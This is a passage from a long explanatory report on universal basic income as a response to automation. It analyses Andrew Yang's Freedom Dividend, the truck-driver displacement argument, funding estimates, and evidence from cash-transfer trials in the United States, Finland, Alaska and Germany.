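The trials also became known for appearing to break up marriages. In 1983 the sociologists Groeneveld, Hannan and Tuma reported that the Seattle and Denver plans had raised separation rates among black and white couples by 40 to 60 percent. One possible reason was that a woman who left her husband could now count on an income of her own. But that explanation is hard to reconcile with the finding that the least generous plans had the largest effect and the most generous had none.

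Munnell recounts that the economist Glen Cain reanalysed the data. Cain left out couples without children, separated families who received only money from those who were also offered training, and used all five years of the longer plans. The effects became small and inconsistent. Tuma replied that Cain's own estimates for the payments alone were still large, with increases of 17 percent for white couples and 31 percent for black couples. Dividing the sample into small groups had made it harder to distinguish a real effect from chance.

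Both sides were using data from Seattle. When Riddell and Riddell analysed the sites separately, they found that the increase in divorce came entirely from Seattle, with no evidence of an effect in Denver or Manitoba. Families who received payments in Manitoba also reported greater happiness and marital satisfaction. The original finding is therefore weak evidence against a guaranteed income, although the trials were too small and short to show how a permanent one would affect marriage.

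### What the trials can tell about displaced workers

The trials selected families for having low incomes, not for having lost a job. The New Jersey trial accepted only families whose usual income was at most 150 percent of the poverty line. That limit would be roughly $49,500 for a family of four today, so a trucker earning the median $58,600 would not qualify. The Seattle and Denver trials accepted families with incomes up to 325 percent of the poverty line, which would have included many truckers, but their results are averages for all enrolled families.

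The trials came closest to testing cash payments during mass layoffs in Seattle and in Gary, where the steel industry was collapsing, but the comparisons are least reliable in those two cities. Denver provides better evidence that most people with an income floor keep working, though a worker whose occupation has disappeared might behave differently. With more time to look for work, such a worker could find a better job, but their skills could also go out of date.

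The payments may also have helped people move. Munnell reports that families who received payments in Seattle and Denver moved away 50 percent more often than families in the control group. That would matter in a town like Carrow, where the new jobs are 300 miles away, though this result also relies partly on data from Seattle.

The plans would have insured workers against a pay cut much better than the UBI in Mankiw's example. When a family already receiving a payment loses earnings, its payment rises by the withdrawal rate times the loss. With a guarantee of $33,000, about the current poverty line for a family of four, and a withdrawal rate of 50 percent, a driver supporting the family on $58,600 would receive $3,700. If the driver's pay fell to $36,000, the payment would rise to $15,000, replacing half of the lost wages. Mankiw's 20 percent tax rate would replace only a fifth. But the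 50 percent rate also halves the family's gain from any extra work, which weakens the incentive to earn.

No trial could show what would happen if everyone had such a guarantee, because only a small number of families in each city received payments, and those families did not pay higher taxes to fund them. Employers also had little reason to change wages for so few people. The trials therefore leave out the effects that cause most of the harm in Daruich and Fernández's model.

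## Andrew Yang's Freedom Dividend and the truck-driver argument

Andrew Yang, an American businessman, ran for president in the 2020 election on a promise to pay every adult citizen $1,000 a month. Like the Ad Hoc Committee in 1964, he argued that automation would soon eliminate jobs faster than new ones appeared, and truck drivers were his main example. The payment would have equaled about a quarter of a typical trucker's pay, and the taxes he proposed would have covered about half the program's cost. By late 2026, very few truckers had lost their jobs to automation.

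### How truckers became the standard example

In May 2015 the truck maker Daimler put a self-driving truck on the road in Nevada, with a driver aboard who could take over. The following week Santens, in *Self-Driving Trucks Are Going to Hit Us Like a Human-Driven Truck*, set out most of the argument that people still make. He started from a map that showed truck driving as the most common job in many American states. Truckers earned about $40,000 a year without a degree, and their spending supported towns along the highways. Santens compared these towns with Glenrio, Texas, which declined after an interstate highway bypassed Route 66. He wanted a UBI so that people could still buy what the machines produced.

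Santens thought the only real barrier to driverless trucks was "purely legal in nature", so they could arrive "at any time". He was wrong, because companies still needed years to turn demonstrations into a daily service.

Andy Stern, a former president of the Service Employees International Union, made a similar case in *Raising the Floor* (2016), a book he wrote with Lee Kravitz. "I think the tipping point will be driverless trucks," Stern told BuzzFeed News. He expected two or three million people nationwide to lose their jobs, which would make the job losses in steel and cars "look tiny". He also wanted a UBI because it would act as a permanent strike fund. In October 2016, an article published by the World Economic Forum (2016) called truck and taxi drivers "currently the most discussed example" of automation.

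Yang took up the argument in his 2018 book *The War on Normal People* and then in his campaign. "We have five to 10 years before truckers lose their jobs," he said early that year in a New York Times interview reprinted by WRAL TechWire. He was just as worried about shop, call-centre and fast-food workers, but said in MIT Technology Review's *Universal income vs. the robots* (2018) that he focused on trucking "because it's something people understand". He also thought truckers were more likely than other workers to riot or block highways, especially owner-operators who had borrowed to buy a truck.

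### Truck stops and motels

Truckers buy meals and rooms on the road, so Santens, Stern and Yang all counted other people's jobs as well as the drivers'. In *Self-Driving Vehicles*, an extract from his book, Yang estimated how much spending towns would lose. His campaign, Yang2020, gave two more job counts in *The Freedom Dividend, Defined* and *Ease the Transition to Self-Driving Vehicles*. The figures vary widely.

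| Where the figure appears | Other jobs | Whose jobs they are |
|---|---|---|
| Santens, 2015 | 5.2 million | People in the trucking industry who don't drive |
| Stern, 2016 | 6.8 million | Workers in car repair, insurance, rest stops, petrol stations and emergency rooms |
| Yang's book, 2018 | Up to 5.2 million | Workers at truck stops, diners, motels and other businesses |
| Campaign page on the dividend | 12 million | Workers in truck stops and motels |
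| Campaign page on self-driving vehicles | Over 7 million | Workers who serve truckers, load freight or service trucks |

Santens and Yang both used the figure 5.2 million, but for different groups of people. Many of the people Santens counted would keep their jobs, because someone still has to load and repair a driverless truck.

Yang's estimate of lost spending also implies far fewer than 12 million jobs. He assumed that each of 3.5 million truckers spends $5,000 a year on the road, $17.5 billion in total. If all of that went on wages of $25,000 a year, it would pay for 700,000 jobs, which matches his book's mention of "hundreds of thousands of additional job losses".

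Even 700,000 jobs is probably too high, because the 3.5 million drivers include people who deliver parcels and pizzas and sleep at home. At Yang's figure of $5,000 each, the roughly 400,000 long-haul drivers would spend $2 billion a year, enough to pay for 80,000 jobs. That figure may be too low for them, since it is only about $21 for each of the 240 nights a year that Yang says truckers spend away from home. At $15,000 each, their spending would pay for 240,000 jobs. Losing that many jobs would still be a disaster for some small towns.

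### The terms of the plan

Yang called his UBI the Freedom Dividend. Every citizen over 18 would have received $1,000 a month from January 2021, whatever they earned. An early version ended the payments at 64. Immigrants without citizenship would have paid the new taxes but not received the dividend.

People on certain benefits would have had to choose between them and the dividend. Pomerleau's *Does Andrew Yang's "Freedom Dividend" Proposal Add Up?* lists food stamps, cash welfare for families, Supplemental Security Income and the nutrition programme for mothers and young children. Someone receiving $300 a month in food stamps would have gained $700 by switching, while someone receiving $1,300 in benefits would have done better to keep them. People would have kept Social Security pensions, disability insurance and veterans' disability payments on top of the dividend. Unemployment insurance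 is not on that list, so a driver who qualified for it could probably have received the dividend as well.

The main new tax was a 10 percent value-added tax (VAT), which companies pay at each stage of production and largely pass on in their prices. Groceries and clothing would have been exempt. Yang chose a VAT partly because governments cannot collect income tax from robots. He also proposed a carbon tax, a tax on financial transactions and higher taxes on top earners.

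For truckers, Yang also proposed appointing a "trucking czar" to oversee the change and taxing the profits from self-driving trucks to give displaced drivers severance pay. He relied on an estimate by the bank Morgan Stanley that automated freight would save $168 billion a year, including $70 billion in labour costs. In his book, he wrote that companies could pay drivers $40,000 a year to stay at home and still save almost $100 billion. That figure is correct for 1.75 million drivers, who would receive $70 billion in total. Paying 3.5 million drivers would cost $140 billion and leave $28 billion in savings.

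The severance tax would raise almost nothing today. Aurora and Kodiak both lose money, and in the earlier cost example a carrier saves only about $7,500 a year for each driver it replaces.

### Gross and net cost

The gross cost is simple to work out. There were about 236 million adult citizens, so the government would have paid out

236 million × $12,000 = $2.8 trillion a year.

The Center for Public Integrity instead multiplied the payment by all 253.2 million adults and got $253.2 billion a month, or just over $3 trillion a year. The lower figure fits the plan better because only citizens would have qualified.

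The net cost depends on how much the government would have recovered. The table compares the campaign's figures, in billions of dollars a year, with those of Pomerleau, who was then at the Tax Foundation.

| | Campaign | Pomerleau |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent VAT | 800 | 952 |
| Other new taxes | Whatever was still needed | 339 |
| Savings on existing benefits | Part of the 500 to 600 then spent | 151 |
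| Savings on health care, prisons and homelessness | 100 to 200 or more | Not counted |
| Change in revenue as the economy grows or shrinks | +800 to +900 | −124 |
| Left to borrow | 0 | 1,482 |

Most of the disagreement is about growth. The campaign cited a study by the Roosevelt Institute, a left-leaning think tank, which estimated that a UBI of this size would make the economy about 12.5 percent larger, but only if the government borrowed to pay for it. If progressive taxes paid for it, the estimate was a little over 2 percent. By the campaign's own ratio of revenue to growth, 2 percent growth would bring in only about $140 billion.

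Pomerleau expected the economy to shrink by 3 percent, because higher taxes would make work less rewarding. His estimate is generous to Yang in another respect, since it assumes the VAT applies to everything. A VAT that exempted groceries and clothing would raise less and leave a larger funding gap.

Max Ghenis of the UBI Center, a research group, estimated that the plan would add $1.4 trillion a year to the deficit, the Basic Income Earth Network reports. Pomerleau's gap would also be about $1.4 trillion if he did not count the effect of a shrinking economy. This only partly confirms Ghenis's estimate, because Pomerleau took the number of citizens and the savings on benefits from the UBI Center. Ghenis also found that only the richest tenth of people would lose money. That finding leaves out whoever would eventually repay the debt, since about half of every dividend would be borrowed.

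Advocates often reply that the gross cost of a UBI is misleading. The World Economic Forum's *The cost of universal basic income might be lower than you think* (2017) contrasts a gross cost of about $3 trillion with a net transfer of about $900 billion. But using the net figure does not close Yang's funding gap, because that gap is calculated after subtracting all his new taxes.

Pomerleau calculated that the plan would roughly balance if the dividend fell to $750 a month and the VAT rose to 22 percent. Figures for three imaginary households show how much difference this would make. They assume that companies pass on the whole VAT to customers, and they exclude the other taxes.

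| Household | Dividend | VAT at 10 percent | Gain or loss | Gain or loss in the balanced version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laid-off driver and spouse who spend $40,000 on taxed goods | $24,000 | $4,000 | +$20,000 | +$9,200 |
| Disabled single parent who keeps $16,000 of benefits and spends $10,000 on taxed goods | $0 | $1,000 | −$1,000 | −$2,200 |
| Wealthy couple who spend $400,000 on taxed goods | $24,000 | $40,000 | −$16,000 | −$70,000 |

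The driver's family gains under both versions, but less than half as much when taxes cover the cost. The single parent loses because her benefits are worth more than the dividend, so she gets nothing new and pays higher prices. Some benefits rise with prices, which would offset part of her loss. Her loss is consistent with Ghenis's result if that result is for the average person in each tenth of the population.

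### "Both too much and not enough"

The journalist Dylan Matthews supported UBI but thought automation was a bad reason for it. Responding to Stern's argument, he called basic income "both too much and not enough" as an answer to automation. He thought it was too much because lasting mass unemployment was "a fake problem that hasn't happened yet and likely never will". He asked why truck drivers in the 2020s couldn't find other work if laundry workers in the 1940s had. In his view, it was also not enough because it would not make up for the jobs that drivers did lose.

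Matthews was right that the dividend is small compared with a trucker's wage. Yang put truckers' pay at about $46,000 in Big Think's *Automated trucks*, nearly four times the dividend. The payment also stays the same after a layoff. If a driver's pay fell from $46,000 to $24,000, total income with the dividend would still fall by $22,000, from $58,000 to $36,000. Lower spending might reduce the driver's VAT by up to $2,200.

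His argument that the dividend is too much depends on what "temporary" means. New jobs replaced most of those that telephone operators lost, but many of the older operators never regained their earlier economic position. A temporary shock to the economy can therefore justify long-lasting help for particular people, but it does not by itself justify paying everyone.

In Mother Jones' *Mass Unemployment Will Start Around 2025* (2017), Kevin Drum replied that Matthews was worrying about the wrong technology. Software good enough to drive a truck would soon be able to do the other jobs that truckers might move to, so the job losses would last. Drum accepted that a UBI would be inadequate for the first people to lose their jobs, but blamed the rich for resisting a larger one. His reply is strong if AI also ends up doing most new tasks, which is the condition for lasting displacement in the economic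 models.

Yang partly accepted the complaint that the dividend was too small. His campaign described $12,000 as "barely enough to live on in many places", and he also offered truckers severance pay. He still preferred cash to retraining because training millions of people could take decades. The campaign noted that only 37 percent of people in the federal programme for workers hurt by trade were working in the field they had retrained for. But someone who trains as an electrician and becomes a building manager may still have benefited from the training. The campaign also reported that a third of participants in a Michigan scheme remained unemployed, compared with 40 percent of similar people who did not enrol. That comparison suggests a modest benefit, if the two groups were alike.

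A better argument for paying everyone is that it would help towns that lose trucking wages. The campaign calculated that a Missouri town with 5,000 eligible adults would receive $60 million a year. In the earlier example of Carrow, 1,000 drivers lost the same amount in wages. If Carrow had 5,000 eligible adults, the drivers would get only $12 million, but their neighbours would get another $48 million, and spending it could keep diners and repair shops open. A universal payment would therefore replace much more of the town's lost spending than of the drivers' lost wages. The VAT would reduce this benefit, and it would be smaller still if the government raised taxes to cover the whole cost.

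### What truck drivers thought

Most truckers who spoke to reporters did not expect to lose their jobs. Dozens told Business Insider in 2018 and 2019 that their work was too complicated to automate (*Andrew Yang is promising to save truck drivers from their demise*). Bill Gillen, who had driven for 42 years, said he would be impressed when a computer could haul 40 tons over the Rockies in a blizzard. A flatbed driver named Denise thought a machine might take over the driving but not strapping down and covering the load.

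A smaller group was alarmed. Bill Bogar, who organised a truckers' protest in Missouri in August 2019, said, "We are facing annihilation." Another driver, Brian Ward, expected full automation in 10 to 15 years. *‘Creative destruction’ and the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2019), in the owner-operators' association's magazine, Land Line, said that truckers were well aware of the threat. It welcomed Yang's attention to the problem without endorsing him.

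Few of these drivers commented on UBI itself. Daniel McCreary, who hauled chicken feed, thought it favoured billionaires and that companies should pay higher wages instead. Some truckers supported Yang. One raised nearly $10,000 to put a "Yang 2020" design on a trailer, and Overdrive reported that a small group supported him outside a Trump rally in Kentucky. None of this is a representative survey. Yang told Business Insider that he was not very concerned with convincing truckers, because he wanted to solve the problem before it reached them.

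Gillen's doubts about snow still hold, since Aurora's driverless routes are in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. McCreary's confidence that his job would last his lifetime seems less justified. He made nearly a dozen short, repeated trips a shift, and Kodiak's trucks already do similar work in the Permian Basin with nobody aboard.

### The forecasts by late 2026

| Forecast | Position by early December 2026 |
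|---|---|
| Mass adoption of self-driving vehicles begins in 2020 (companies' timelines, in Yang's book) | Aurora's driverless freight service began in April 2025 |
| Half of one ride-hailing company's trips are driverless by 2022 (its own projection, in Yang's book) | Waymo, a rival, had 27 percent of bookings in its part of San Francisco in April 2025 |
| A million truckers are out of work "in just a few years" (Yang, early 2018) | Aurora's trucks had done about as much driving as four long-haul drivers by June 2026 |
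| Truckers lose their jobs in five to ten years (Yang, early 2018) | Very few had, with just over a year of the period left |
| Mass unemployment starts around 2025 (Drum, 2017) | Unemployment was 4 percent in November 2026 |
| A third of American workers lose their jobs to technology in 12 years (Yang's campaign) | The period ends in about 2030 or 2031 |

The number of truckers has probably risen since Yang's campaign. Business Insider put it at 1.8 million in 2019, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 2.06 million heavy-truck drivers in May 2025. The loss of even a million trucking jobs by 2030 now looks very unlikely. If Kodiak reached its target of 5,000 trucks by the end of 2029 and Aurora built 1,000 a year until then, the two fleets would do the work of roughly 20,000 drivers.

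The forecast that a third of workers would lose their jobs does not depend on trucks, so slow progress with driverless trucks does not show whether it is right. The campaign said in one place that a third of workers were "at risk" of losing their jobs, and in another that experts predicted they would lose them. WRAL TechWire's reprint cites a similar McKinsey estimate that up to a third of American jobs might disappear by 2030, and notes that other studies expected new jobs to replace most of the losses.

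The labour market in late 2026 was weak but nowhere near mass unemployment. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Unemployment still fell to 4 percent, but that rate would not count displaced workers who had stopped looking for work.

Some supporters of UBI had warned against depending on such forecasts. One expert consulted for Economic Security Project's *What Does the Debate on Automation Mean for Basic Income?* (2017) called linking the policy to future automation "a big mistake", because nobody could foresee when the job losses would come or how bad they would be. Yang still links UBI to automation, but now cites artificial intelligence more broadly. Scripps News' *Andrew Yang proposes $15K for families as AI transforms US economy*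 (2026) reports that he proposed $15,000 for families in August 2026.

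## Evidence from unconditional cash payments

Several trials since 2017 have given selected groups cash without conditions, and Alaska has paid nearly all its residents a yearly dividend since 1982, but no country has tried a payment as large as Yang's Freedom Dividend. Most recipients kept working. Unemployed Finns on a basic income found about as much work in the first year as other unemployed people did. In the largest American trial, recipients worked one to two hours a week less and did not get better jobs. Hardly any of this money went to people whose occupation had disappeared, so the results apply only indirectly to displaced workers.

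### Finland: a basic income for unemployed people

In 2017 and 2018 Kela, Finland's social insurance institution, paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month, tax-free. It picked them at random from about 175,000 people aged 25 to 58 who had received minimum unemployment benefits in November 2016. The rest served as the comparison group. According to Kela's *Basic income experiment* (2020), recipients could not refuse the payment, because refusals would have skewed the results.

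The payment roughly equalled the after-tax benefit it replaced, so recipients were better off only if they found a job. Other unemployed people lost 50 cents of benefit for every euro they earned above €300 a month, while basic-income recipients kept the whole €560. The tax rates in *Removing Welfare Traps* (Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen, 2021) imply that taking a job at €2,000 a month left the average person in the comparison group about €690 better off, and the average recipient about €1,150 better off. Recipients also no longer had to look for work to get their money, which could have made them less likely to find a job.

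| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Average days worked in the comparison group | 49.1 | 77.3 |
| Extra days worked by basic-income recipients | 1.5 | 6.6 |
| Margin of error (95 percent) | −2.3 to +5.4 | +1.3 to +11.9 |

The first-year difference is small enough to be due to chance. The second-year difference is probably real, but a change in the benefit rules makes its cause hard to determine.

On January 1, 2018, the government introduced an "activation model" that cut unemployment benefit by 4.65 percent for three months if a person had neither worked for 18 hours nor spent five days in an employment programme during the previous three months. Someone on the full minimum benefit of €697 a month could lose about €32 a month. For basic-income recipients, the cut applied only to any benefit paid on top of the €560, so a parent with one child might lose €5 a month.

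Basic Income Today reports that the new rules applied to about two-thirds of the comparison group and slightly less than half of the recipients. It argues that the rules must have raised employment more in the comparison group, so basic income's true effect was larger than 6.6 days. That may be so, but the rules also gave people a reason to join programmes, which left them less time to look for a job. Verho and colleagues add that publicity about the reform may have most influenced recipients, who had more to gain from working. The second-year estimate could therefore be too low or too high.

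Even the first-year result is informative, because the reward for working had risen so much. A Canadian trial had topped up the wages of single mothers who left welfare for full-time work. Verho and colleagues calculate that if the Finns had responded as strongly, their employment would have risen by about a quarter, far outside the margin of error. The response was probably weaker partly because recipients gained the full €560 only in jobs paying at least €1,700 a month, which many could not get. A third of the people in the Finnish trial had only a basic education, and about one in six had a medical condition that the employment service had recorded as limiting their job prospects.

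Dropping the job-search requirement also changed behaviour less than one might expect. In the first year, recipients spent only 11 percent fewer days in employment programmes than the comparison group, and about two-thirds still drew up a job-search plan with an adviser. But many had a financial reason to stay involved. Programmes paid participants extra, and 42 percent of recipients had previously received more than €560 because they had children. To claim the difference, they had to follow the usual rules. The trial therefore provides rather little evidence of how people behave when nobody requires them to look for work.

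Recipients who answered Kela's telephone survey near the end of the experiment were more satisfied with their lives than the comparison group. They also reported less depression and loneliness, better concentration and more confidence in their finances. People who remained unemployed received about the same amount as before, so the results suggest that a dependable payment may improve wellbeing even when it is no larger. However, the people who answered may not have been typical.

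The Finnish trial included few recently displaced workers because people receiving earnings-related unemployment benefits were not eligible. Finns who lose a steady job and belong to an unemployment fund can receive these benefits for up to 400 weekdays, and the average payment in 2017 was €1,371 a month. Trial participants had worked an average of 24 days in 2016, so they were more like truckers who have been out of work for years than truckers who lost their jobs last month.

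### OpenResearch: $1,000 a month in Texas and Illinois

*As new tech threatens jobs, Silicon Valley promotes no-strings cash aid* (Ludden, 2024) traces the largest American trial to 2016, when Sam Altman of OpenAI offered to fund research into basic income because he expected technology to destroy jobs while creating great wealth. His non-profit, OpenResearch, ran the study.

From November 2020 to October 2023, a study in and around Dallas and Chicago gave 1,000 randomly chosen people $1,000 a month and 2,000 others $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40 when they joined, with household incomes of up to three times the poverty line. Household income averaged about $29,900 a year, so the larger payment raised it by roughly 40 percent. About 58 percent of participants had a job at the start. Pathways to Work, a US government review of employment research, rates the study's design as high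 quality. One strength is that 96 percent of participants were still answering the main survey in the third year.

The table gives the main results of *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised September 2025). Each figure compares people who received $1,000 with those who received $50.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Share with a job | −3.9 percentage points |
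| Hours worked | −1 to −2 a week |
| Individual income, without the payments | −$1,800 a year (about 5 percent) |
| Average time out of work between jobs | +0.8 months, compared with 7.8 |
| Hourly pay of those in work | −$0.11, which could be chance |
| Completed degrees | No clear difference |

The estimated fall in employment is 2.2 percentage points based on participants' own answers and 6.6 points based on employers' reports to the state. The 3.9 figure combines the two. Many articles about the trial still use the first version of the results, from July 2024, in which the fall was about 2 points.

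Recipients' partners cut their hours by about as much as the recipients did. Household income, excluding the payment, fell by about 29 cents for each dollar received, leaving households about 71 cents better off. Two-parent families in the Seattle and Denver trials of the 1970s kept only about a third of their extra benefits, partly because those plans reduced the payment as earnings rose.

The gap in employment grew during the trial and then narrowed towards the end, when recipients were also searching harder for jobs. This pattern is consistent with recipients knowing that the money was about to stop, and it makes a three-year trial a poor guide to the effects of a permanent payment.

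### Did the cash help people find better jobs?

The trial offers little support for the argument that cash lets displaced workers turn down a bad job and wait for a better one. Recipients took longer to find work and were more likely to be looking, but they applied for about 0.8 fewer jobs over three months than the comparison group, which averaged 5.5. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* interprets this as greater selectivity, and notes that recipients who were searching were 5.5 percentage points more likely to insist on interesting or meaningful work.

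Vivalt and colleagues are more cautious. They asked about so many things that a few differences would turn up by chance, and the preference for meaningful work is no longer statistically significant once they correct for this. Recipients applied for much the same kinds of jobs as other participants. The jobs they got were no better in pay, stability or working conditions, and the study was large enough to rule out an average pay gain of more than 60 cents an hour.

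Some individuals did benefit. A woman whom OpenResearch calls Lisa took an entry-level job that paid less than she needed and covered the gap with the payments. Two years later, after two promotions, she was earning nearly $100,000. The averages show that cases like hers were rare.

The results on training are similar. Recipients in their twenties may have spent more time in education, but the difference is too small to distinguish from chance, and older recipients, if anything, spent less. Before the results came out, Vivalt and colleagues asked other economists to predict them. The typical prediction was that college enrolment would rise by 2.5 to 4.4 percentage points, but it rose by 0.2 in the final year.

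By the end of the study, 12 percent of the comparison group had moved to a different local labour market, and the share was 1.9 percentage points higher among recipients. Such payments could help people leave a town like Carrow, but the places recipients moved to did not have clearly better job prospects.

These results may not carry over to a 50-year-old trucker. The participants were about 30 on average and earned around $21,000 a year, so most had no well-paid occupation to lose. An experienced worker who takes the first job available might give up much more pay than they would, and might benefit more from having time to search.

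### Two readings of the fall in work

People who agree on the figures still disagree about whether working less was a bad result. Critics think it was, because recipients and their partners produced and earned less and did not use the time to gain qualifications, start more businesses or find better jobs. The economist Michael Strain told Ludden that a permanent payment could worsen a long decline in employment among some groups.

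Supporters see the same fall as people using the money to gain time they value. Nathan halved his 50-hour week to be with his four-year-old son. Shawn, who had been working 72 hours a week, mostly wanted a rest. OpenResearch reports that recipients also came to regard work as more important, so they do not seem to have cut their hours because they had stopped valuing it. Luke Shaefer, who studies cash programmes at the University of Michigan, told The 19th (2024) that the effects on employment were hard to see "as anything but modest". He said this before the revision, which roughly doubled the estimated fall in employment but barely changed the estimate for hours.

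According to participants' time diaries, the largest share of the freed time went to leisure, and parents did not spend measurably more time on childcare. Nathan's case is therefore not typical. Leisure has value to the person who chooses it, but taxpayers may be less willing to pay for it than for care or training.

Comparisons between small groups are too uncertain to show whether particular groups explain the average effect. OpenResearch found that people over 30 hardly changed their hours, while those under 30 and single parents worked less. But Vivalt and colleagues found that income fell more among people without children, which is hard to reconcile with an explanation based on single parents.

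In the first year, wellbeing rose and stress and worries about food fell. All three then returned to the comparison group's levels, so a study that ended after one year would have found a clear success.

### Smaller American pilots

OpenResearch paid more money for longer than most recent American trials. Vivalt and colleagues summarise several others.

| Trial | Recipients | Payment | Comparison group | Effect on work |
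|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chelsea, Massachusetts | 1,067 residents | $400 a month for nine months | 730 residents | No clear effect |
| Compton, California | 695 low-income households | About $450 a month for two years | 1,402 households | Moderate fall in income, without the payments |
| Baby's First Years, four cities | 400 low-income mothers | $333 a month for six years | 600 mothers on $20 a month | No clear effect |

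*What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, counts at least 122 American pilots between 2017 and 2025, which paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people. The payments raised the share of people in work by an average of 0.8 percentage points across the 30 randomised trials that reported on employment, but lowered it by an average of 3.2 points in the four largest.

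The large trials deserve more weight. If 60 percent of people would have jobs without any payment, chance alone can easily produce an employment difference of 14 percentage points in either direction in a pilot with 100 recipients and 100 others. With 1,000 recipients and 2,000 others, as in the OpenResearch trial, the figure is about 4 points. Many small pilots also lost touch with a lot of participants, and people who stop answering may have fared differently from those who continue.

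Supporters have begun to argue for paying people at particular moments instead of judging cash by its average effect. Economic Security Project's *Right on Time* (2026) gives examples of large effects at such moments. Among young people leaving foster care in New York City, homelessness fell from 13 percent to 1 percent within a year. Among young parents in Baltimore, applications for education or training more than doubled. The report also lists layoffs as a time when cash should help, which is plausible, but its leading examples are about other kinds of upheaval. A payment timed to a layoff would also go only to displaced workers, so it would no longer be universal.

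### Alaska: a yearly payment to nearly everyone

Alaska's dividend is the closest thing in the United States to a long-running UBI. Each year the state pays out part of the returns on an investment fund it built from oil revenue. Nearly everyone who has lived there for at least a year qualifies, including children. The dividend was $331 at its lowest, in 1984, and has mostly exceeded $1,000 since 1996. It reached $2,072 in 2015.

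Almost every Alaskan gets the dividend, so researchers have no unpaid group within the state for comparison. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, Jones and Marinescu (2022) combined other states into a "synthetic" Alaska. Suppose a mixture of 60 percent of one state and 40 percent of another had the same employment rate as Alaska before 1982, and its industries and ages were similar. The mixture's employment rate after 1982 is then an estimate of what Alaska's would have been without the dividend.

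"The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers" found no effect of Alaska's annual dividend on the share of Alaskans with a job. The share working part-time was 1.8 percentage points higher, an increase of 17 percent. The study does not establish whether some full-time workers cut their hours or people who would not otherwise have worked took part-time jobs.

The result is surprising, since other research suggests that extra income leads people to work a little less. Jones and Marinescu think that recipients' spending made up for it. They combined earlier estimates of both effects. Applied to a town with 10,000 people, the figures work out as follows:

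1. Everyone receives the dividend, and 170 people stop working because they need the money less.
2. Recipients spend much of the dividend in local shops, restaurants and garages.
3. Those businesses need more staff and employ 100 more people.
4. Employment falls by 70 instead of 170.

The actual result was slightly better than this calculation predicts, but within the range of uncertainty. Some indirect evidence also supports the explanation. Employment seemed to fall in industries that gain little from local spending because they sell mainly outside Alaska, but it hardly changed in those that serve local customers. Jones and Marinescu call this evidence only suggestive.

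A trial that pays scattered individuals would miss almost all of the spending effect. A thousand people spread across Dallas, Chicago and the surrounding counties cannot noticeably increase any shop's sales. Employment might therefore fall less if everyone received the money than it did in the OpenResearch trial.

The effect of cash payments on demand also depends on where the money comes from. Alaska's dividend comes from investments, so Alaskans do not have to pay a new tax to receive it. A national UBI funded by taxes would move spending power from some people to others, and would create extra demand only if the recipients spent more of each dollar than the taxpayers would have. A town like Carrow would be closer to Alaska's position, since most of the tax would come from elsewhere.

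Alaska's dividend is also small. An average family received about $3,900 a year, and the 2015 payment of $2,072 per person is less than 4 percent of a heavy-truck driver's median pay. Few people could quit a job on that amount, and it would do little for someone who had lost one. Alaska shows that a modest universal payment can last for decades without noticeably reducing employment, but it doesn't show what effect $12,000 a year would have.

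### Germany: single people who already had an income

In June 2021 the German non-profit Mein Grundeinkommen ("My Basic Income") began paying 122 people €1,200 a month for three years. About 140,000 private donors funded the study, according to DIW Berlin, the economic research institute that helped run it. WU Vienna, another partner, says the researchers worked independently of the non-profit. More than two million people applied, the broadcaster DW reports, and a comparison group of 1,580 answered the same questions as the recipients.

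Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues published the main results of *Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen* in April 2025. The 107 recipients in their analysis did not withdraw from the labour market, and their mental health was better than that of the comparison group. WU Vienna says the study "debunks the widespread stereotype" that a basic income makes people lazy. The study is good evidence against the idea that most people would quit, but it is too small to rule out a modest fall in work. A drop as large as OpenResearch's 3.9 points would have meant only about four of the 107 recipients leaving their jobs.

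The recipients were also well placed to keep working. KVIA reports that they were aged 21 to 40, lived alone and already earned at least €1,100 a month. None had a partner's wages to rely on, and the payments were temporary.

The more useful finding for displaced workers may be that recipients saved about a third of the money. They saved about €400 a month, or €14,400 over three years, enough to replace the payment for another year. A UBI that starts before a layoff could therefore help workers build savings to use afterwards, which a scheme that starts only at the layoff cannot do. But people need money to spare in order to save, and OpenResearch's recipients, who were poorer, saved almost nothing on balance.

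### The AI Dividend

In March 2026 two American non-profits, the AI Commons Project and What We Will, began paying $1,000 a month to 25 to 50 people who had lost jobs, pay or opportunities to artificial intelligence. The payments, called the AI Dividend, last a year, and recipients can spend them as they like. The organisers started with $300,000, enough to pay 25 people for the full year. They hoped to distribute $3 million during 2026, enough for 250 people, with help from large AI companies.

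BIEN notes that the scheme does not meet its definition of basic income. Only people harmed by AI can receive the money, so it is a guaranteed income for displaced workers, though a recipient may have lost only some freelance work rather than a job.

Payments limited to workers affected by AI also require someone to decide whether AI was responsible, which a payment to everyone avoids. Gizmodo's *A Program Is Now Sending Basic Income Payments to AI-Impacted Workers* mentions "AI washing", in which a company blames AI for layoffs it made for other reasons. Conversely, a company can quietly leave posts unfilled because software does the work.

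The AI Dividend has no results yet, since the first recipients were due to be paid until early 2027. Even then, the results could show how people used the money, but the group is too small to show whether it changed their chances of finding work. Google has funded pilots in the San Francisco Bay Area that paid about $1,300 a month for a year. Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026) describes a mother who used the money to help support her mother and sister while attending community college. Such accounts show what families need, but not how they would have managed without the payments.

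### What no trial has tested

No trial has permanently paid everyone in a community that had lost its main occupation. Finland paid unemployed people, but they were scattered across the country and the money stopped after two years. Alaska pays almost everyone indefinitely, but the amount is small and the state has not lost most of its jobs. The 1970s trials in Seattle and Gary took place during mass layoffs, but the comparisons there were unreliable.

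Trial results could overstate or understate the effects of a basic income in a town like Carrow. Employment might fall further if the payment were permanent, but recipients' spending could keep some local businesses open. A driver with no jobs nearby cannot respond to a payment by working more, however strong the incentive. None of the recent trials raised taxes to fund the payments, and in some economic models such tax increases cause much of the damage.

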